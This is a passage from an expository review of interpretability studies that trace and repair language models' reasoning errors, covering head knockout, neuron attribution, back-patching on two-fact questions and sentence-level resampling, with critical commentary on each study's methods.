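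In the output of two of these heads, the wrong name had an average rank of 2.5 and the right name 4.3, among roughly 150,000 tokens. So the right name had also reached the upper layers, and the same heads wrote both names. Removing one head in the first layer made the right name rank above the wrong one in both heads' output, which is good evidence that these two heads passed on the error rather than causing it.

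However, where these heads appear depends on how they are scored. If the score isn't divided by the original probability, nearly all of them appear in the last two or three layers, and scoring each head by its raw logit puts many in the first. Li and colleagues prefer their own version because it matches the layers where the names rise in rank. But those ranks also come from the logit lens, which they acknowledge can misread intermediate vectors.

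### Removing a single head

An error that only surfaces in the upper layers may depend on heads much lower down. To find these, Li and colleagues knocked out each of the model's 784 heads in turn, at every position, and measured

effect = p(token) − p(token, head removed)

Removing certain heads, mostly in the first layer, ruined both correct and wrong predictions. Other heads mattered only for wrong predictions, and Li and colleagues call these *erroneous processing heads*. In ten errors involving names, removing any one of four such heads raised the average probability of the right name by about 0.6. New samples of 100 errors and 300 correct predictions on each of two tasks gave similar results, and removing the heads left most of the correct predictions intact.

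Removing one of the four heads was enough to correct these errors, so the errors depended on each head. If each head had produced the wrong name independently, the other three should have preserved the error. After a repair, 14 of the 15 most important heads matched those in predictions that had been correct from the start, which suggests that the model used its normal mechanism for copying names.

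The label "erroneous" describes a head's effect on a particular prediction, and the same head can be useful elsewhere. Li and colleagues list eight heads in Qwen2.5-7B whose removal can correct errors across several tasks. Two of them, head 3 in the first layer and head 11 in the fourth, are also among the heads needed for the parity task. Removing head 11 corrects errors in multiplication but makes correct predictions wrong in parity.

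All eight are in the first four layers, where they help process every token of the problem, so removing one changes much more than a single choice of name. Tan and colleagues recommend intervening in the last six to eight layers instead, because relevance at the final position changed most there. They didn't test this advice. The two findings are compatible, since a preference can become visible in the upper layers and still depend on how the lower layers process the input.

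### Correcting errors as the model writes

The best indication of how often removing one head restores the right token comes from a small language model that Li and colleagues trained to choose among the eight heads. Removing its first choice corrected 79.6% of the errors on tasks from its training and 53.4% on two new tasks. The 79.6% figure excludes errors that could not be corrected by removing any one of the eight heads. Li and colleagues say there were few of these, but they would be the most likely to have several routes that were each sufficient to produce the wrong token.

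Their automatic method, *test-time correction of reasoning*, watches the entropy of each prediction:

H = −Σ_t p_t · ln p_t

where p_t is the probability of token t. Entropy is zero when the model is certain. If it exceeds 0.3, the method picks three heads, removes each one separately, and takes a majority vote on the next token. The next table gives the average accuracy over all seven tasks. In the last column, an oracle marks the exact position of every error. Problem lengths differ between models, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

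| Model | Unmodified | Automatic correction | Correction with oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 60.1% | 64.5% | 69.2% |
| Phi-3 mini | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.5% | 82.1% | 86.1% |

Automatic correction raised Qwen2.5 7B's average accuracy by 6.8 points; with the oracle, the gain was 19.6 points. The reported oracle average is 61.3%, but the seven task scores average 60.9%. Each task had only about 100 problems, so small gains on single tasks are uncertain. But across the four models in the main experiment, accuracy rose in 26 of 28 model-task combinations.

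The entropy threshold probably explains much of the gap between the two methods. In the parity task, Qwen2.5 7B's wrong predictions had an average entropy of 0.097, about what results when one token has a probability of 98%. Because entropy can't be negative, an average that low means at most about a third of the errors can exceed the threshold of 0.3. The model was confident in most of its wrong names, so most of its errors didn't trigger the detector.

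The oracle identifies a position and also reveals that the model's first choice there is wrong, which would help any procedure that replaces the token. Li and colleagues tried excluding the model's original token and sampling another, but this barely helped with parity and made performance on two other tasks much worse. Repeating that comparison with the oracle for both methods would show how much of the 19.6 points comes from removing the right heads.

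Training Qwen2.5 7B itself on the right tokens at the same positions raised its average only to 43.9%, so the benefit doesn't come simply from having seen the answers.

Even with the oracle, more than a third of the problems go unsolved, and Llama 3 8B solves none of the multiplications. In these cases, the model may never have computed the right token, or several routes may lead to the wrong one. The tasks are also unusually regular, because worked examples in the prompt fix the format of the solution. On Big-GSM, a set of longer word problems, the gain was only 1.7 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 1.4 for Phi-3. The gain was larger for R1-Distill 7B, a reasoning model. With one head chosen for each of three tasks, its average accuracy rose from 43.6% to 47.6%, and its traces became 14% shorter.

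### How much a neuron contributes to a token

Heads move information, but calculations such as the power of 1.0175 probably rely heavily on neurons. A neuron with activation n adds n · w to the residual stream, where w is its fixed output vector. Ignoring the final rescaling, its direct contribution to the lead of the wrong token is

n · (w · u_wrong − w · u_right)

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2, and its output vector gives 0.8 for "sin" and 0.3 for "+". The neuron adds 2 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 1 logit to the lead of "sin" over "+". This calculation misses the neuron's indirect effects through later heads and neurons.

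Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, include many of these indirect effects by multiplying each activation by a gradient:

contribution = n · ∂m/∂n

Here m is the quantity to explain, such as a logit difference. The gradient comes from a linearised version of the model, which gives the same output for the input under study but holds certain quantities fixed, including the attention weights. Linearising the model makes the gradients less noisy, and calculating them requires only one backward pass.

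But because this method holds the attention weights fixed, its score leaves out any effect a neuron has on the output by changing where a later head attends. If the sine term disappeared because a neuron directed a head to the wrong term, the method could miss that neuron.

Arora and colleagues tested the scores on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They selected a *circuit*, a small set of neurons with high scores, and evaluated its faithfulness and completeness. *Faithfulness* measures how much of the logit difference remains when every neuron outside the circuit takes its average value. *Completeness* measures how much remains when the neurons inside the circuit take their average values instead. An ideal circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

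About 200 neurons came close to both, although the model has some 460,000 neurons at every position. Earlier researchers often assumed that single neurons mix too many concepts to be useful, so they trained additional networks, called *sparse autoencoders*, to separate the concepts. In this test, neurons did about as well without the extra training.

If either of two independent routes can produce a wrong token, a circuit containing only one of them is faithful, because it still produces the error on its own. But the circuit isn't complete, because the error remains when the circuit is removed. Showing that a few neurons are enough to produce an error therefore doesn't show that removing them would correct it.

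### Neurons in state-capital questions

Arora and colleagues then used the method on 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer this one, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin without writing down the middle step. The method found 257 important neurons for this question. The researchers picked out 23 with clear automatic descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups. These included neurons for "Texas", neurons that promote capitals in general, and neurons that promote "Austin".

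To test each group, they multiplied its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name capitals of other states, as expected if those neurons carry the middle step. Changing the "state" group's activations didn't change the model's top answer, even though those neurons had high scores. They may only pass on information, or other neurons may do the same job.

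Arora and colleagues found one especially influential neuron in the upper layers. By varying its activation between zero and twice its normal value, they could switch the top answer from the capital (the result of the second step) to the state (the result of the first) in most of the 50 questions. If a model wrongly answers "Texas", a researcher could check whether this neuron's activation was unusually low. But the study covers how the model produces its answers, not why it makes mistakes, and natural errors may have a different cause from those forced by changing the neuron.

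To explain an error, m would also have to change to the logit of the wrong token minus that of the right one. For these questions, m was the sum of the five highest logits. A neuron that raises "Austin" and "Dallas" equally scores highly on that measure, although it has no effect on the choice between them.

### Neuron groups for different kinds of failure

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *NeuReasoner*, did look for neurons associated with failures. They distinguish errors within a step, such as a wrong calculation; failures between attempts, where the model keeps trying similar approaches without progress; and failures across a whole problem, where it thinks far too long about an easy question. They examined only the middle layer of each model and counted its attention heads as neurons too. Each component c gets a score for every token y that the model wrote:

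φ(c) = u_y · h_c

where h_c is the part of the internal vector that comes from c. They kept the components that were among the highest-scoring at all the relevant positions, such as every token of a faulty step. This gave them a separate group for each kind of failure:

| Failure | Mostly found in | Pattern of activation |
|---|---|---|
| Error within a step | Feed-forward neurons | Sharp spikes |
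| No progress between attempts | Attention heads | Regular oscillation |
| Overlong reasoning on an easy problem | Feed-forward neurons | Early drop, whereas activity continues on hard problems |

The selection doesn't show that these components are related to errors, because the score measures how much they support the token the model wrote, not how much more they support it than the correct token. A neuron that supports mathematical text in general would score highly throughout both faulty and correct steps. The activation patterns are more informative because, for the first two kinds of failure, Dong and colleagues compared faulty continuations with others from the same point.

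Even so, the failure could have caused the patterns. A model that repeats similar attempts keeps writing similar text, so many of its components should oscillate too. For the third kind, the comparison was between easy and hard questions, so the pattern may only reflect difficulty.

NeuReasoner uses the patterns to intervene. Small networks monitor how quickly and regularly the activations fluctuate. When they detect one of the first two failures, the program inserts a special token that the model has been fine-tuned to follow with a diagnosis and a correction. When they detect an easy problem, the program inserts a sentence that ends the reasoning.

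Across six models and five benchmarks, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 7.8 points, and the models wrote 20% to 63% fewer tokens. The largest gain was on AIME25, where R1-Distill Llama 8B improved from 28.9% to 36.7%. Dong and colleagues say they averaged five runs, but their AIME25 scores are consistent with three runs of the 30 problems, not five. With three runs, the 7.8-point gain is seven more correct answers in 90 attempts.

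Removing all the detectors lowered R1-Distill 32B's score on MATH-500 from 96.3% to 93.5%, about the same as the original model's 93.3%. Removing only the detector for errors within a step lowered it to 94.5%. The GPQA results are harder to trust because the complete system scores 62.3% in the main results and 66.2% in this comparison, a difference larger than the effect of any single detector.

The detectors could work just as well if the neurons only reflected an error that began elsewhere. In these tests, Dong and colleagues switched off detectors but never the neurons. They could test whether the neurons contribute to the errors by silencing them just before a faulty step and comparing the result with silencing equally active neurons from the same layer. Training detectors on randomly chosen neurons would show only whether the selected neurons are better indicators than others.

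## Finding the break when the intermediate step is not written

A model sometimes takes two steps at once without writing down the result of the first. That intermediate result then has no token that researchers could mask or edit, so they have to look for it in the model's internal vectors.

Most studies of such silent steps use questions that combine two facts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which the model has to complete immediately. John Lennon performed "Imagine", and his spouse was Yoko Ono. Lennon is the *linking entity*, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. Models often know both facts and still get the combined question wrong. Researchers have proposed at least three explanations, all compatible with the best-known repair.

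### Where the two facts become readable

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied six Llama and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They started from 82,020 questions and removed those that a model could answer by a shortcut, for example by completing "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono". For each model, they sampled 172 to 656 questions it answered correctly and 202 to 595 it got wrong. For every question a model got wrong, it answered correctly when asked for each fact separately.

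They read the vectors with *Patchscopes*, which copies a vector from the question into a placeholder in a second prompt. That prompt lists names with short descriptions, so the model continues by naming whatever the vector seems to represent. If the model writes "John Lennon", the linking entity counts as readable in the layer the vector came from.

The linking entity was readable at the last token of "Imagine" in 41% to 78% of cases, and the answer usually became readable at the final "is" several layers later. The table gives the average layer at which each first became readable.

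| Model (number of layers) | Linking entity, right cases | Linking entity, wrong cases | Answer, right cases | Answer, wrong cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 17.2 |

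Biran and colleagues conclude that the models look up the first fact in the lower layers and the second in the upper ones. If information about Lennon reaches the last position too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact that his spouse was Yoko Ono.

The differences between right and wrong cases fit this explanation only loosely. In four models, the linking entity appeared 0.2 to 3 layers later in wrong cases than in right ones, and in the other two it appeared slightly earlier. Biran and colleagues also report that in five of the six models, information left "Imagine" earlier in wrong cases, perhaps before the model had identified Lennon. However, when they blocked attention from "is" to "Imagine", they counted any change in the output for wrong cases, but only the loss of the correct answer for right cases. The looser criterion for wrong cases could itself make the information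 seem to move earlier.

The answer was also readable at "is" in 33% to 65% of the wrong cases. In those cases, the model may have retrieved "Yoko Ono" but failed to output it, which is a different failure from retrieving the second fact too late.

### Copying a late vector back to an early layer

If the lookup happens too late, a second pass through the lower layers should help. In *back-patching*, Biran and colleagues recorded the vector at one position in a later layer, reran the question, and inserted the vector at the same position in an earlier layer. They did this separately at "Imagine" and at "is".

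| Model | Wrong cases | Rescued at "Imagine" | Rescued at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 351 | 41.0% | 42.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 413 | 32.4% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 371 | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 595 | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 66.3% | 56.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 63.2% | 61.8% |

A question counts as rescued if patching between any pair of layers produces the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by luck, the search would rescue 39% of the questions, about as many as it did in Llama 3 8B at "Imagine". Patches are not independent, so the 39% is only an illustration, but it shows why the rescue rates need a control.

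The best control would be to run the same search with vectors of the same size from unrelated questions. Mehrafarin and colleagues tested random vectors in their study of written reasoning, and also measured the share of all patches that succeeded. When the written reasoning had failed, the median share across questions was only 8%. Biran and colleagues report neither a random control nor this share for their two-fact questions.

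*Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) did include a random search when it applied back-patching to a related problem. Gemma 2 9B had to work out from context, for example, whether "bank" meant a riverside or a financial institution. Adding random noise to the vectors helped far less than back-patching. But the noise was only 1% or 5% of the size of the values it changed, so it may have disturbed the model much less than a vector from another layer would.

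Lepori and colleagues' other control is more convincing. Back-patching gives the inserted vector extra layers of processing, which might help regardless of what the vector contains. So they also held the vector constant in every layer between the target and the source. This worked about as well as ordinary back-patching, so in their task the benefit came from having the information earlier.

Another way to avoid lucky hits is to fix the layers in advance. *Auto-Patching* (Jan, Tahory and colleagues, 2025) always copies from layer 15 to layer 8 in Llama 2 7B and lets a classifier choose the positions. On 1,024 two-fact questions, accuracy rose from 18.5% to 23.6%, compared with 27.4% when the model wrote out its reasoning. The net gain equals only 6% of the questions the model originally got wrong. These questions are harder to correct because the model may not know both facts, but the classifier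 seems to have learned from the questions used to test it, which would inflate the gain.

Back-patching with a fixed pair of layers can also help with images. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) chose the best pair for each of five tasks and raised accuracy on image questions by 4.6 points on average. The method helped less on text versions of the same questions in about 79% of cases, which is some evidence that extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain.

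### Following logits through neurons

In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) rearranged the question so that the relations come in the order the model needs them, as in "Imagine's performer's spouse is". The model then processes "performer" before it reads "spouse", whereas in the version used by Biran and colleagues it reads both relations before it reaches "Imagine". The two studies may therefore describe different failures.

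Their method, *logit flow*, scores single neurons, as in the work on written reasoning, but it also divides each attention head into small units called attention neurons. The importance of a neuron is how much its output v raises the log-probability of the predicted token s:

importance(v) = log p(s | h + v) − log p(s | h)

Here h is the vector entering the layer, and p comes from the logit lens.

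Neurons in the lower layers rarely raise the answer directly, but they can activate attention neurons higher up. Yu and colleagues therefore give a feed-forward neuron with output u a second score:

score(u) = Σ_a importance(a) · (k_a · u)

The sum covers the 300 most important attention neurons, and k_a is the vector that determines how strongly an input activates attention neuron a. If u has inner products of 3 and 1 with the k vectors of two attention neurons whose importance is 0.2 and 0.5, it scores 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.1. The score does not measure any effect u has on where a head attends.

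They first applied logit flow to 889 single-fact questions that Llama 2 7B answered correctly, and found four stages. For "Imagine's performer is", these would be:

1. Feed-forward neurons at "Imagine" add information associated with the song.
2. Attention neurons extract that information.
3. Feed-forward neurons at "performer" and "is" combine it with the relation.
4. Attention and feed-forward neurons at these positions extract "John Lennon".

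The first two stages occur mostly in layers 7 to 20 and the others in layers 20 to 31. This order makes sense because, at "Imagine", the model has no information about whether the question will ask for the performer or the producer.

The model ranked three candidates for each of 568 two-fact questions in which all three entities are people. The right answer ranked highest in 52.3% of cases, the linking entity in 42.4%, and the answer to a question that skips the first relation in 5.3%.

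The first relation word had more influence when the model wrongly favored the linking entity over the correct answer. In activation patching, its share of the total influence was 5.4% in wrong cases and 1.7% in right ones for Llama 2 7B, and 18.0% and 5.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. Yu and colleagues explain this as a competition between the linking entity and the correct answer. In our example, the upper layers at "performer" already represent "John Lennon" as the likely next word. When an attention head copies this to the last position around layer 28, it raises the probability of both Lennon and Ono, but Lennon's more.

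The comparison may exaggerate the difference. Logit flow measures support for the token the model predicts, which is Lennon in the wrong cases and Ono in the right ones. A position that represents Lennon will give more support to Lennon. Scoring the difference between the Lennon and Ono logits in both groups would avoid this.

### Adding attention to higher layers

Yu and colleagues then built *back attention*, a small module that lets a lower layer use information from higher ones. After the model processes the question normally, the module attends from a low layer to the higher layers at all positions, adds the result to the low layer's input, and reruns the model from there. Back attention is a trainable form of back-patching that can also move information between positions.

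With the module at layer 6, four models' accuracy on the dataset from Biran and colleagues rose from 6.5–11.5% to 37.0–47.8%. Llama 3.1 8B's average across five reasoning and arithmetic datasets rose from 46.9% to 77.0%.

These figures compare a module fine-tuned for the task with a model that had no such training, so some of the gain probably comes from the training itself. A fairer comparison would train a module of the same size that reads only from its own layer. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues trained small models from scratch on the same additions. A one-layer model reached 83.8%, a one-layer model with back attention 93.8%, and a two-layer model 92.5%. Training data can't explain the gain from back attention here, but back attention also runs the layer twice, so the gain may come from the extra computation.

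### When the answer appears before the linking entity

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, dispute that models look up facts one after another. If models did, the first linking entity should become readable at an earlier layer than the final answer. They call the reverse *layer-order inversion*. They applied Patchscopes to questions with two to four facts, using 408 that GPT-J 6B answered correctly and 1,214 that Llama 3 8B answered correctly. The next table gives the average layers at which the linking entity became readable at the subject ("Imagine" in our example) and the answer became readable at the last token.

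| Model | Facts | First linking entity | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J 6B | 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J 6B | 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

On average, the order is reversed only for Llama 3 on four-fact questions, but the reversal is much more common in individual questions. Among Llama 3's questions where both entities were readable, the answer came first in 37% of those with two facts, 46% with three and 70% with four.

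Some of these inversions may be noise. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Patchscopes can produce random text from low layers, including common entities, such as countries, that happen to match the answer. Even one chance match can make an answer seem readable too early. When they kept only the 10% of outputs most similar to the question, the inversion on four-fact questions shrank from 1.4 layers to between 0.2 and 0.8. Counting how often the same answer appears when Patchscopes reads vectors from unrelated questions would be a useful check.

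Liu and colleagues explain inversion as *recall-and-extract*. The lower layers recall many associated entities at once, including at the last token, where the model has read the whole question. Attention in the upper layers then selects the answer. In our example, the model might recall Yoko Ono from the words "spouse", "performer" and "Imagine" together before it has identified Lennon. On this view, a model can fail because it recalls the answer too weakly in the lower layers or doesn't select it in the upper ones. Consistent with this, later entities were readable less often when the models answered wrongly.

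To test whether early recall affects the answer, they replaced vectors with ones from a run in which noise had corrupted the subject. In GPT-J, replacing low-layer vectors at the last tokens lowered the right answer's probability more than replacing them at the subject. In Llama 3, replacing them at the last tokens had much less effect than at the subject. So Llama 3, which has the clearest inversion, seems to depend little on early recall at the end of the question. GPT-J seems to depend on it more but shows no inversion on average.

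Liu and colleagues also reinterpret back-patching, suggesting that inserting a vector from a late layer into a low one compensates for weak recall by making the later entities more likely to come up. They did not run a new back-patching experiment to test this.

### One repair, several explanations

| Explanation | What goes wrong | Why back-patching would help | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
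| Late lookup (Biran and colleagues) | Lennon reaches "is" after the layers that store the second fact | Those layers get Lennon in time | Delaying Lennon's arrival causes errors |
| Competition (Yu and colleagues) | "John Lennon" outweighs "Yoko Ono" | Lower layers can add more support for Ono | Removing direct support for Lennon restores Ono |
| Weak recall (Liu and colleagues) | The lower layers don't bring up Ono strongly enough | The late vector strengthens recall | Strengthening early recall of Ono at "is" restores the answer |

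All three accounts explain why a model can know both facts and still fail, and why writing "John Lennon" in the text helps. If the readings are reliable, the late-lookup account explains less well why some answers become readable before the linking entity. The competition account best explains why the linking entity is such a common wrong answer in the rearranged questions.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies another possible break in a small model trained from scratch. The eight-layer model always failed on two-fact questions when it had seen the second fact only on its own during training. Its lower layers still formed the linking entity. For facts seen only on their own, however, its upper layers had learned only to convert a finished answer into output, and they couldn't use the linking entity to look up the second fact. Training only the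 upper layers to do this lookup substantially improved accuracy, and so did running the same four layers twice.

*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) instead attributes the failure to a mismatch between the linking entity as an output and as an input. Its fix is to add training examples in which the model simply repeats an entity. Each fix is consistent with the explanation behind it, but both could work by teaching the model to use its own intermediate results as inputs.

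A successful repair shows that the model can reach the right answer after a particular change. To identify the original fault, researchers also have to show that the repair works through the proposed mechanism and that competing explanations predict different results.

An experiment could distinguish late lookup from weak recall by taking a question the model gets wrong until back-patching at "Imagine" corrects it, then repeating the patch while holding the low-layer vectors at "is" at their values from the failed run. If the patch works by strengthening early recall of Yoko Ono at "is", the answer should be wrong again. If it works because information about Lennon reaches "is" through attention in the middle layers, the answer should stay correct, and blocking that attention should make it wrong. None of the three papers reports such a test.

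The competition account is easier to check. When the model answers "John Lennon", researchers could exclude that name and see whether "Yoko Ono" is the model's next choice. If it usually is, the model had found the right answer but "John Lennon" outweighed it. Each of the three explanations may be right for different questions, so reporting how many errors fit each one would be more informative than looking for a single explanation.

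## Testing a suspected cause by intervention

The best way to test a suspected cause is to change only that cause and see whether the error disappears. Researchers can change different things in a language model to answer different questions.

| Intervention | What the experimenter changes | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Later tokens cannot attend to a step, but the text stays the same | Whether later predictions depend on reading that step |
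| Knockout | A head or neuron outputs zero | Whether a prediction depends on that component |
| Patching | An internal vector comes from another run | Whether that vector is enough to change the prediction |
| Editing | A step has different wording | Whether the written content matters |
| Resampling | The model writes the rest of the trace again, many times | How a step affects the final outcome |

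### Direct and total effects

If a model rewrites everything after a changed step, the steps between that step and the outcome change too, and the difference in outcome is the *total effect* of the change by all routes. The *direct effect* is the difference in outcome when those intermediate steps are kept as they were.

A step can be important even if its direct effect is small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model keeps the sine term in 90% of continuations after deriving +36sinθ correctly. If the experimenter deletes the term from the derivation and lets the model write the rest, the four-term line will usually lack it too, and the rate might fall to 2%, a total effect of 88 points. If the experimenter deletes the term from the derivation but leaves it in the four-term line, the model can copy it from there, and the rate might fall only to 85%, a direct effect of 5 points.

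A similar distinction separates necessary from sufficient causes. If either copy of +36sinθ is enough for the model to keep the term, each copy is sufficient but not necessary. If the model needs both a head to fetch the term and certain neurons to turn it into "+", each is necessary but not sufficient. Removing something tests whether it is necessary, and adding it tests whether it is sufficient, but only for the trace and model at hand. For instance, if knocking out one head corrects a wrong name, that head was necessary for the error. This doesn't show whether the head would cause the same error in a run that normally goes right.

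### Resampling from every sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) combined resampling, attention weights and masking to find the sentences that steer a reasoning trace. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and chose ten problems from the MATH dataset that the model solves 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace, giving 20 traces with an average of 144 sentences.

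For every sentence S, they generated 100 continuations that keep it and 100 in which the model writes a new sentence T in its place. The *counterfactual importance* of S is

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ]

Here p(A) is the distribution of final answers with S, and p(A′ | T ≉ S) is the distribution without it, counting only continuations where T differs in meaning from S. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL adds up p′(a) · ln(p′(a)/p(a)) over all answers a, where p′ is the distribution without S. It is zero if the two distributions are equal. If there are only two answers, and the right one appears 80% of the time with S and 40% without it, the importance is 0.38. If S instead lowers the rate from 80% to 40%, the importance is 0.33. The importance is positive in both cases, so anyone looking for an error also has to check whether S raises or lowers accuracy.

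The filter on meaning removes replacements that repeat S, because they reveal little about what S contributed. A small language model turns each sentence into a vector, and two sentences count as different if the cosine similarity of their vectors is below 0.8. This works poorly for dropped terms. A line that ends in −468sinθ and one that ends in −432sinθ are nearly identical in wording, so the filter would probably discard the comparison that matters. Calculations also tend to come out the same when the model rewrites them, which leaves few continuations to count, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that the scores become unreliable with fewer than about ten. For the sine term, it would be better to sort the continuations by whether they keep +36.

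Resampling gave the highest importance to sentences that make a plan or express doubt, and less to calculations. An older method, which interrupts the trace and forces an immediate answer, ranks calculations highest. It misses the value of a good plan because the model has no chance to carry the plan out. The resampling results showed the same pattern in R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

The same continuations can show how one sentence affects a later sentence F:

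importance(S → F) = P(F appears | S) − P(F appears | T ≉ S)

In one incorrect trace, the model must find how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers from 1 to 488. It counts 187 fours and 98 eights, gets a difference of 89, and writes that this seems large. That remark raises the probability of several later checks by 25 to 32 percentage points. But the mistake is in the count of fours in the units place, which should be 49, not 48, making the correct difference 90. A later check that strongly affects the final answer starts with the hundreds place, where the count was already correct. Influence scores identify the sentences that most affected the rest of the trace, which may not include the sentence with the mistake.

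### Receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues also looked for heads that concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. For each head, they averaged the attention that a sentence receives from all sentences at least four places later. They found that some heads have sharp peaks at particular sentences and called these *receiver heads*. They measured sharpness with kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are extreme. A head's kurtosis on half of the problems correlated at .67 with its kurtosis on the other half, so the property is fairly stable.

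The 16 sharpest heads mostly attended to the same sentences, with an average correlation of .60. But the correlation among randomly chosen heads was almost as high, at .45, so much of this overlap isn't specific to receiver heads. Receiver heads attended most to sentences that plan, express doubt or check earlier work, and little to calculations.

To test whether receiver heads matter, the researchers removed them and had the model solve 32 problems 16 times each. With no heads removed, its accuracy was 64.1%. Removing 256 of the 1,920 heads lowered accuracy to 48.8% when they were receiver heads and 52.7% when they were other heads from the same layers. Removing 512 lowered it to 27.7% and 37.3%, respectively. Only the difference at 512 heads was statistically significant. Receiver heads therefore seem somewhat more important than others. But removing over a quarter of all heads disrupts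 much else, so the experiment doesn't show whether receiver heads matter because they carry information from the sentences they focus on.

Position may also distort the scores. Dilution favours early sentences, while late sentences are closer on average to the text that attends to them. Bogdan and colleagues ignored pairs of sentences very close together but made no other correction. In exploratory checks, they found no sign that position explained their results.

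### Masking one sentence at a time

For their third method, they masked attention to one sentence in all heads and layers, kept the text fixed, and measured how much the model's predictions changed at every later token. They describe the result as the direct effect of one sentence on another, but it is direct only in the sense that the text in between cannot change. The sentences in between can't attend to the masked sentence either, so their internal vectors change, which can affect predictions in later sentences. To measure only the effect of a later sentence attending to the earlier one, one would mask the earlier sentence from that later sentence alone.

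The three methods agree only weakly:

| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | .22 |
| Receiver-head attention and masking | .19 |
| Masking and resampling, all pairs of sentences | .20 |
| Masking and resampling, fewer than five sentences apart | .34 |

Bogdan and colleagues see the correlation between masking and resampling results as support for both methods. It was positive in 19 of 20 traces, and they expected it to be modest because the methods capture different aspects of causation and resampling is noisy. The methods agree better on nearby sentences, which is reasonable because there is less text in between to carry indirect effects.

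Noise alone is unlikely to explain the low correlations. If both methods measured the same thing and the masking scores contained no noise, a correlation of .20 would mean that noise made up 96% of the variation in the resampling scores. Repeating the resampling would show how reliable these scores are, but Bogdan and colleagues don't report doing so.

Even this limited agreement may only reflect the distance between sentences. Neighbouring sentences probably influence each other more on both measures, which would produce a positive correlation even if the methods agreed on nothing else. Distance could also affect the figure of .34, because distances within that group still range from one to four. Comparing only pairs at the same distance would remove the problem. The methods mostly seem to measure different things, so neither does much to validate the other.

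### Twenty bits or nineteen

The case study in *Thought Anchors* examines a trace in which a model correctly answers how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that each of the five digits takes four bits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits.

Accuracy across continuations falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13, the model proposes converting the number to decimal first, and accuracy jumps. The model then computes 419,430, which needs 19 bits because it lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹. It points out the conflict with its earlier answer, repeats the calculation, and suggests that leading zeros don't count. Of five printed alternatives to sentence 13, two led to the right answer and three to a wrong one.

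Masking reveals links between distant sentences. Masking sentence 12, where the model first doubts the 20-bit figure, affects sentence 43, which states the conflicting result, and sentence 66, which explains the conflict. Masking sentence 32, which contains the decimal result, affects the sentences where the model decides to check that result and confirms it.

The resampling result is good evidence that sentence 13 corrected this trace. The explanation based on the masking links is more tentative, because the researchers picked five links that fit a plausible story from the 2,701 possible pairs among the 74 sentences printed from the trace. They could test this explanation by removing the doubt in sentence 12 and counting how often the model still detects the conflict.

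### Attributing each step to earlier steps

Resampling each sentence of a 150-sentence trace 100 times takes 15,000 continuations. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) propose a method that takes less compute, *AttriCoT*, in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. It estimates how much each part of the question or trace contributed to the text the model actually wrote later. For the same trace and a ten-sentence question, it needs about 160 forward passes and generates no new text.

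AttriCoT deletes one sentence at a time and records the average log-probability per token of every later sentence. It then fits a linear model for each later sentence t:

average log-probability of t = γ_t + Σ_s β_st · z_s

z_s is 1 if sentence s is present and 0 if it is missing. If each run deletes only one sentence and the fit has no penalty for large coefficients, β_st is the drop in t's average log-probability when s is deleted. For example, if deleting s lowers the average from −0.2 to −0.5, β_st is 0.3. A negative value means that s made t less likely.

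The masking method in *Thought Anchors* measures any change in the model's predictions, including shifts among tokens the model did not write. AttriCoT considers only the tokens the model wrote and tracks whether their probability rose or fell. Wei and colleagues compared the two methods on four reasoning models and five datasets. For each sentence, they deleted the earlier sentences that a method ranked highest, up to 20% of them, and measured how far the sentence's log-probability fell.

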